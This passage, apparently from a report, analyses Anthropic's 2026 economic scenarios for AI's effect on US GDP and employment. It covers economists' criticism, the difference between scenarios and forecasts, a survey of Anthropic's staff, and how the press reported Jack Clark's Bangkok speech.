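A footnote in the paper gives another reason to doubt the finding. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so investors may demand a higher return when growth is fast. The current model leaves this out. Korinek and colleagues write that including it could raise the return on capital substantially, and they plan to do so in a future version. A higher return would lower wages unless something else offsets it, most of all in the extreme scenario. Average wages could still rise, but Anthropic should have stated the condition beside the finding,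 as the paper does.

State of AI also points to the paper's case that combines the substantial scenario's AI with heavier automation and scarce capital. In that case, workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of what GDP would be without AI. This is a useful counterexample to the idea that only extremely powerful AI could hurt workers as a group. But State of AI goes too far in calling the case closer to current patterns of use. The case requires AI to do 90 percent of its tasks without a person, compared with half to three quarters in current use of Claude. In a discussion at Harvard on 24 September, McCrory said that Anthropic's data looked more like AI helping skilled workers than replacing them.

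### Economists' criticism and Anthropic's interest

Few economists from outside Anthropic appear by name in the coverage, and those who do mostly question how fast the economy could grow. Moll and Imas doubted that growth would reach double digits. Jason Furman, chief economist in the Obama administration, spoke with McCrory at the Harvard event. *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*, a Wallstreetcn report by Zhao Ying (赵颖, 2026), quotes him as saying that the parts of the economy AI has not automated could hold back overall growth. The model already includes a version of this effect, because its tasks complement one another, and growth still reaches 15 percent in the extreme scenario. Furman's point is therefore a reason to doubt the scenario's assumptions about reach and use more than the model's structure.

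Anthropic itself published a longer list of objections in the explorer's disclaimer and replied that many of them are limitations of the current model. The disclaimer doesn't name the reviewer behind each objection or give the number who shared it. Readers know that Acemoglu and Autor commented on the draft, but not whether either thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment.

A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in a model in which AI always makes the country richer. Some of the model's starting values come from Anthropic's own records of how people use Claude, and State of AI points out that outsiders can't audit those records. The records matter less for 2030 than they might seem to, because the values for that year are assumptions that anyone can replace in the explorer.

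In its report on the researchers, Axios mentions a separate accusation from critics, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favors large companies. The accusation is about the companies in general, and Axios doesn't apply it to the economic paper. Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt", and because he had just resigned, he had less reason than his former colleagues to promote the company. Gizmodo had almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's economic material made the future look too good. Gizmodo's article includes no response from Anthropic.

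Some commentators with no apparent stake in Anthropic found good news in the scenarios. *The Blue-Collar Boom Inside Anthropic’s AI Model* (Welborn, 2026), on the conservative site HotAir, republishes part of a column by John Carney and Alex Marlow of Breitbart. Carney and Marlow ask whether AI might bring a "blue-collar renaissance" and describe the substantial scenario as a boom in productivity and investment that leaves people plenty of work. They dismiss the extreme scenario as "science fiction-like", but report its unemployment rate and note that the scenarios have no probabilities attached. Their optimism about manual work depends on the model leaving out fast robotics.

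The paper is an odd piece of promotion, because it includes results that Anthropic's critics now use, including falling wages and a scenario in which workers as a group gain almost nothing. It also reflects a disagreement inside the company. In July, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as "publicly straddling two positions", since McCrory was saying that disruption to jobs had not yet appeared while Amodei repeatedly predicted it. McCrory accepted that self-improving AI could produce something like the explosive change Amodei fears, but not as soon or on the same scale. The paper doesn't rank its three scenarios, so it is compatible with both men's views. At Harvard, McCrory even discussed a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, to discourage excessive use of AI. He compared it to taxes on carbon and tobacco.

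## Scenarios or forecasts: what the authors said and what Anthropic did with the figures

Korinek and colleagues described their three scenarios as conditional and declined to rank them. Many September headlines left out the conditions. In October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark presented the largest GDP figure to economists, bankers and policymakers in Bangkok, and a new round of reports called it a forecast. By then Anthropic had also published a survey of its own staff, whose answers imply even faster growth than the extreme scenario.

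### What a scenario can get right

The substantial scenario assumes that AI can do 30 percent of the economy's tasks and that people use it for 40 percent of those. With these and the scenario's other settings, GDP in the model ends up 8.3 percent higher than without AI. This result is conditional, so it doesn't become false if AI never gets that far. Regulators' stress tests similarly estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and a year without one doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

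The model could still turn out to be wrong. If AI matched the substantial scenario's settings in 2030 but the economy was growing by 2 percent a year, economists would have good reason to reject the model, unless something it leaves out, such as a recession, explained the difference. They could check growth, unemployment and the labor share against official statistics, but they could never check the 8.3 percent directly, because nobody will observe a United States without AI.

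Korinek and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of comparing published estimates of AI's effects. These estimates come from very different frameworks, so it is often unclear whether two economists disagree about AI or about how economies work. They want to turn such disputes into "disagreements about a few measurable parameters".

Suppose one economist thinks AI will be able to do 50 percent of all tasks but that people will use it for only 24 percent of those tasks. Another puts the figures at 30 percent and 40 percent. Both forecasts imply that AI will do or assist 12 percent of the economy's work. The model uses only the product of the two numbers, so if the economists agree on everything else, it produces the same GDP for both. They may still disagree about jobs if one expects AI to work alone and the other expects it to help people.

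This is an advantage only for disagreements that the model has a setting for. The reviewers who doubted that exposed occupations will shrink can't enter that view in the explorer.

### Where the paper comes close to forecasting

Despite their disclaimer, the authors sometimes write as if one of the three scenarios would come true. In their conclusion, they expect future data to "tell us which scenario we are in" and say that it may become clearer within a year or two "which of these worlds we are heading toward". Those phrases make sense only if the future will resemble one of the three, but AI could have the extreme scenario's reach and the modest scenario's use.

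They also argue that their settings are realistic, using much the same evidence a forecaster would collect. Their values for AI's reach in 2030 run from the low end to near the high end of what other researchers have rated as feasible. They defend their values for use by comparing them with the rapid spread of chatbots and the much slower spread of earlier technologies. They match the substantial scenario to what they call "the forecasts that circulated from financial and consulting institutions in 2023".

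The paper also uses the word "predictions", which its introduction rejects. Before setting out the equations, the authors say they will "present the model's predictions relative to a counterfactual economy without AI". Economists use "prediction" for anything that follows from a model's assumptions, however unlikely those are. Most newspaper readers don't, so a headline that says "Anthropic's model predicts" can mislead them even when it is correct in the economists' sense.

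Two of the authors' conclusions do imply something about likelihood. If nobody can rule out the extreme scenario, its probability is above zero, but it could be as low as one in a thousand. Calling it "prudent" to prepare for disruption implies a little more, because preparing is worthwhile if the chance of disruption, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, exceeds the cost of preparing. If preparation would prevent a loss 50 times its cost, any chance above 2 percent is enough.

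The authors report in their abstract that the median survey respondent's answers are consistent with the substantial scenario. They present this as a finding about opinion, but because the scenario is also the middle one, readers may well take it for a central estimate.

The authors make only a weak claim about likelihood, that each scenario is plausible enough to plan for. A reporter could fairly write that Anthropic's economists consider growth of 15 percent possible, but calling it a forecast would go well beyond what they claimed.

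### What Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same five authors published on 16 October, compared the answers of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary on the PyTorchKR forum, 1,334 employees had answered mostly the same questions as the 10,980 adults in August. The summary also gives the average share of working hours and the growth rates in the table.

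| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they now do at work | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
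| Median GDP growth in 2030 that the model derives from their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The typical Anthropic employee's answers imply growth of 17.1 percent, slightly more than the 15.4 percent in the scenario Anthropic presented to the public as extreme. The staff, like the public, gave their beliefs about AI and did not predict GDP themselves.

The Nobel question produced the most striking gap, but it has a limited effect on the growth figures. It covers one of eight tasks in the survey, and expecting AI to manage one more task raises a person's estimate of AI's reach by only about 7 percentage points. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to the difference in growth.

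That makes the 17.1 percent figure fragile. In the questionnaire for US adults, the time question is about a task in the respondent's own job that today's AI is well suited for. Finishing in a quarter of the time is a productivity gain of 300 percent, and 59 percent of staff reported at least that much. The extreme scenario assumes a gain of 123 percent in 2030. Korinek and colleagues based their starting values of 35 to 57 percent on field trials and companies at the frontier.

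Anthropic's employees use AI heavily and know its strengths, so they may be right about their own work. But the calculation applies their experience to sales staff, teachers and office clerks across the country. People who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many employees presumably benefit financially if the company succeeds.

Among both staff and the public, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in the two groups. According to the summary, the authors think the groups have different experiences of what AI can do, but probably not different theories of the labor market. This is good evidence for the authors' case for a shared model, because the model helped them find where the two groups disagree.

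Anthropic surveyed its staff in August, but the September paper includes only the public's answers. Reporters that month could therefore write that Americans' beliefs pointed to the substantial scenario, but not that Anthropic employees' beliefs pointed beyond the extreme one. NPR had placed Clark between the economists and the AI experts, and readers had little reason to think that the extreme scenario was close to a typical view inside the company.

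### Clark's speech in Bangkok

Clark spoke on 17 October at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) noted that he was giving the Per Jacobsson Foundation lecture. Two days later, Clark (2026) published the speech as "Inside the Event Horizon" in his newsletter, *Import AI 477*. He added that the published text leaves out the remarks he improvised.

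Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) gives the clearest account of what Clark said about GDP. He compares $44 trillion with a current level of just over $30 trillion and concedes that the number "sounds very outlandish". He defends it as "implicated by the technology continuing to get better", probably meaning "implied". He adds that economic doctrine suggests such growth would require new industries and inventions. None of the reports of the speech mentions him giving a probability.

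The condition he states is far from enough to produce the figure, because AI continues to spread and reach more tasks in all three scenarios. In the modest scenario, its reach grows from 14 to 20 percent of tasks and people use it twice as often, but GDP in 2030 is only $34.1 trillion. Reaching $44.4 trillion takes the extreme scenario's much higher settings and about $66 trillion of extra capital.

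Clark's explanation also differs from the paper's. He linked the $44 trillion to scientific discovery, new inventions and new industries, but in the model, the extreme scenario's growth comes from cheaper cognitive work and the capital that automation attracts. Korinek and colleagues call it a "surprising finding" that faster innovation contributes so little. They also assume that AI creates no new tasks for people in this scenario. Clark may still be right that growth on this scale would require new industries.

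*Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a longer report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press), includes Clark's warning that AI's development could outrun human control and that governments have only a few years to build safeguards. He calls for international cooperation on "unusual and serious rules", as quoted by Reuters. The GDP figure therefore helped him argue that officials should act soon. An unlikely scenario can support that argument if the stakes are high enough, but an audience needs some idea of how unlikely it is.

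Clark also acknowledged job losses in call centers and customer service, and said it was unclear how many jobs new industries would create. 财联社 doesn't mention that the scenario behind his GDP figure has unemployment of 11.9 percent. It does report that Anthropic was preparing to go public, with a listing expected in November, and that its expected valuation had recently fallen from about $2 trillion to around $1.5 trillion. A speech about enormous growth could help the share sale, although Clark spent part of it warning about bioweapons and cyberweapons.

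Clark's own newsletter gives the best grounds for reading the figure as a forecast. He writes that he wanted to tell the audience to "expect significant, rapid change", and that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", meaning a period in which AI rapidly transforms science and society. EconoTimes later reported that he thought GDP could reach $44 trillion "under singularity-like conditions". If that summary is fair, he attached a condition that he believes is already starting to hold. But he had told NPR in September that getting people to use AI would be harder than many think, and no report quotes him saying he expects GDP to reach $44 trillion.

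### How the press reported the speech

The word "forecast" appeared in the first reports. David Lawder of Reuters wrote that one of Anthropic's "internal economic models" was "forecasting" that AI could expand output to $44 trillion. The verb is Lawder's, not part of a quotation from Clark. The same day, The News International ended its headline with "Anthropic model forecasts". In September that outlet had chosen "predicts" itself, but this time Reuters had already used the stronger word.

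Other agencies conveyed more of the uncertainty. In *Anthropic sees AI lifting U.S. GDP to $44 trillion by 2030*, written for the Syrian state agency SANA, Hammoud (2026) called the figure a scenario, "not an established economic outcome". The Thai agency InfoQuest (อินโฟเควสท์, 2026) covered the speech in *IMF&World Bank*.

| Outlet | Date | Verb for the model's result | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|
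| Reuters | 17 October | "forecasting" | AI continues to get better |
| The News International | 17 October | "forecasts" | AI continues to get better |
| Hammoud (SANA) | 18 October | "projects" | "under certain conditions" |
| 财联社 | 18 October | 预测 ("forecasts") | 在特定条件下 ("under specific conditions") |
| อินโฟเควสท์ | 18 October | ประเมิน ("estimates") | ภายใต้เงื่อนไขบางประการ ("under certain conditions") |
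| EconoTimes | 18 October | "puts" | The extreme scenario, with rapid advances and adoption |

Three agencies in three countries used nearly the same phrase about conditions, and Hammoud cites Reuters, so the phrase probably comes from a longer Reuters report. Readers can at least tell from it that the number is conditional. EconoTimes was the only outlet in the table to name the extreme scenario in its headline, and it also gave the GDP figures for the other two scenarios.

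All the others called the model "internal", although Anthropic had released it five weeks earlier. Their readers had no reason to suspect that they could open the explorer and see the lower figures themselves. อินโฟเควสท์ called the economic model an "internal AI model", and so did EconoTimes in another article on 19 October. Readers of either article could easily think that Claude, or a secret successor, had made the prediction.

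Some outlets also overstated the increase or AI's share of it. The rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47 percent, which the Chinese and Thai headlines rounded to "nearly 50 percent" and credited to AI. About 12 points of that rise would happen without AI, because the no-AI path reaches roughly $33.5 trillion by 2030. The paper attributes to AI the 32 percent gap between that path and $44 trillion. The News International wrote that output could "nearly double", which would mean close to $60 trillion.

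### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

On 26 October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported Clark's figure alongside a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, an organization that studies how well people predict events. In each group surveyed, about 80 percent thought the world would look much the same in late 2030 as in 2026. The reporter, Elias Mercer, doesn't identify the groups.

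The comparison makes Clark look like an outlier, which is probably fair for the extreme scenario. An economy 40 percent larger, with nearly 12 percent unemployment, would not look much like 2026. The survey gives much less reason to doubt the substantial scenario, because many people would consider a world with 4.6 percent unemployment, where most office work is still done without AI, much the same.

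As Mercer points out, the survey asked how the world would look, not how large GDP would be. The 80 percent is also a share of people, not a probability. It may include both someone who is 60 percent sure of an unchanged world and someone who is 99 percent sure, and the first could still think a transformed economy deserves serious preparation.

The institute's separate analysis is more useful for judging the model, because it gives reasons why growth could stay modest while AI improves. Economists cited electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect measured productivity. A user of the explorer could represent such slow adoption with a low setting for use. The institute's analysts also listed shortages of energy and chips and the pace of data-center construction. Users could represent these limits with a lower capital supply elasticity, which would reduce GDP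 in the extreme scenario but leave it far above the no-AI path. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger objection to the figure of $44 trillion by 2030 than these supply limits are.

### Parallels in climate science and health news

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute over RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers designed it as a high-end case for a world without climate policy, but many later studies and news reports treated it as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature in 2020 that this was misleading, partly because the scenario would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario the same year because actual emissions had so far stayed close to it.

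Anthropic's label is better, since nobody would confuse "extreme" with "business as usual". But the label helps only if people repeat it, and most outlets reporting Clark's speech didn't. In the climate dispute, specialists also lost track of what a scenario assumed, which suggests that the mistake is not limited to journalists. The dispute has no bearing on whether growth of 15 percent is likely.

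Research on health news gives some idea of where exaggeration starts. In a 2014 BMJ study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the underlying studies and the resulting news stories. When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when the release was accurate. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, because reporters might have overstated the same findings anyway.

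The coverage of Anthropic's scenarios fits that pattern in part. Nolan's misleading description of the extreme scenario came nearly word for word from the explorer, and the agency reports repeated Clark's weak condition unchanged. But journalists introduced the word "forecast" themselves, even though Korinek and colleagues had explicitly rejected the equivalent word. Anthropic made that easier by leaving the statement about probabilities out of the explorer.

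### How to tell which path is under way

Korinek and colleagues list four things to measure: the share of tasks AI can do, the share of firms using it, the gain per task, and the time a displaced worker needs to find a new job. They can't yet estimate how long workers displaced by AI take to find new jobs, because AI has not displaced enough people. The list leaves out the capital supply elasticity, although it can determine whether the average wage rises or falls.

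The paper gives growth curves for reach and use in each scenario, so readers can work out how soon the scenarios diverge. The last row of the table is a rough estimate from the paper's simple productivity formula and excludes the effect of extra capital.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work that AI does or assists, January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
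| The same share, January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| The same share, January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Percentage points that AI adds to productivity growth during 2027 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

At the start of 2027, the three scenarios are too similar for any current survey to distinguish. A year later, the extreme scenario should be fairly easy to recognize, because it would have added nearly 2 percentage points to productivity growth. Telling the modest and substantial scenarios apart would take longer, because productivity growth often varies by half a point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

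The latest productivity figures show no sign of a surge. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range over the previous two years. In the model, productivity grows by 1.67 percent a year without AI, but the difference doesn't measure AI's effect, because the official figure excludes government and productivity in private business usually grows faster than in the economy as a whole.

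Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached about a quarter. If the share had grown along the paper's curves for AI use, it would have risen in a year to about 22 percent in the modest scenario, 27 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. The actual increase falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. The comparison is rough because a firm that uses AI for one report a month counts the same as one that uses it all day.
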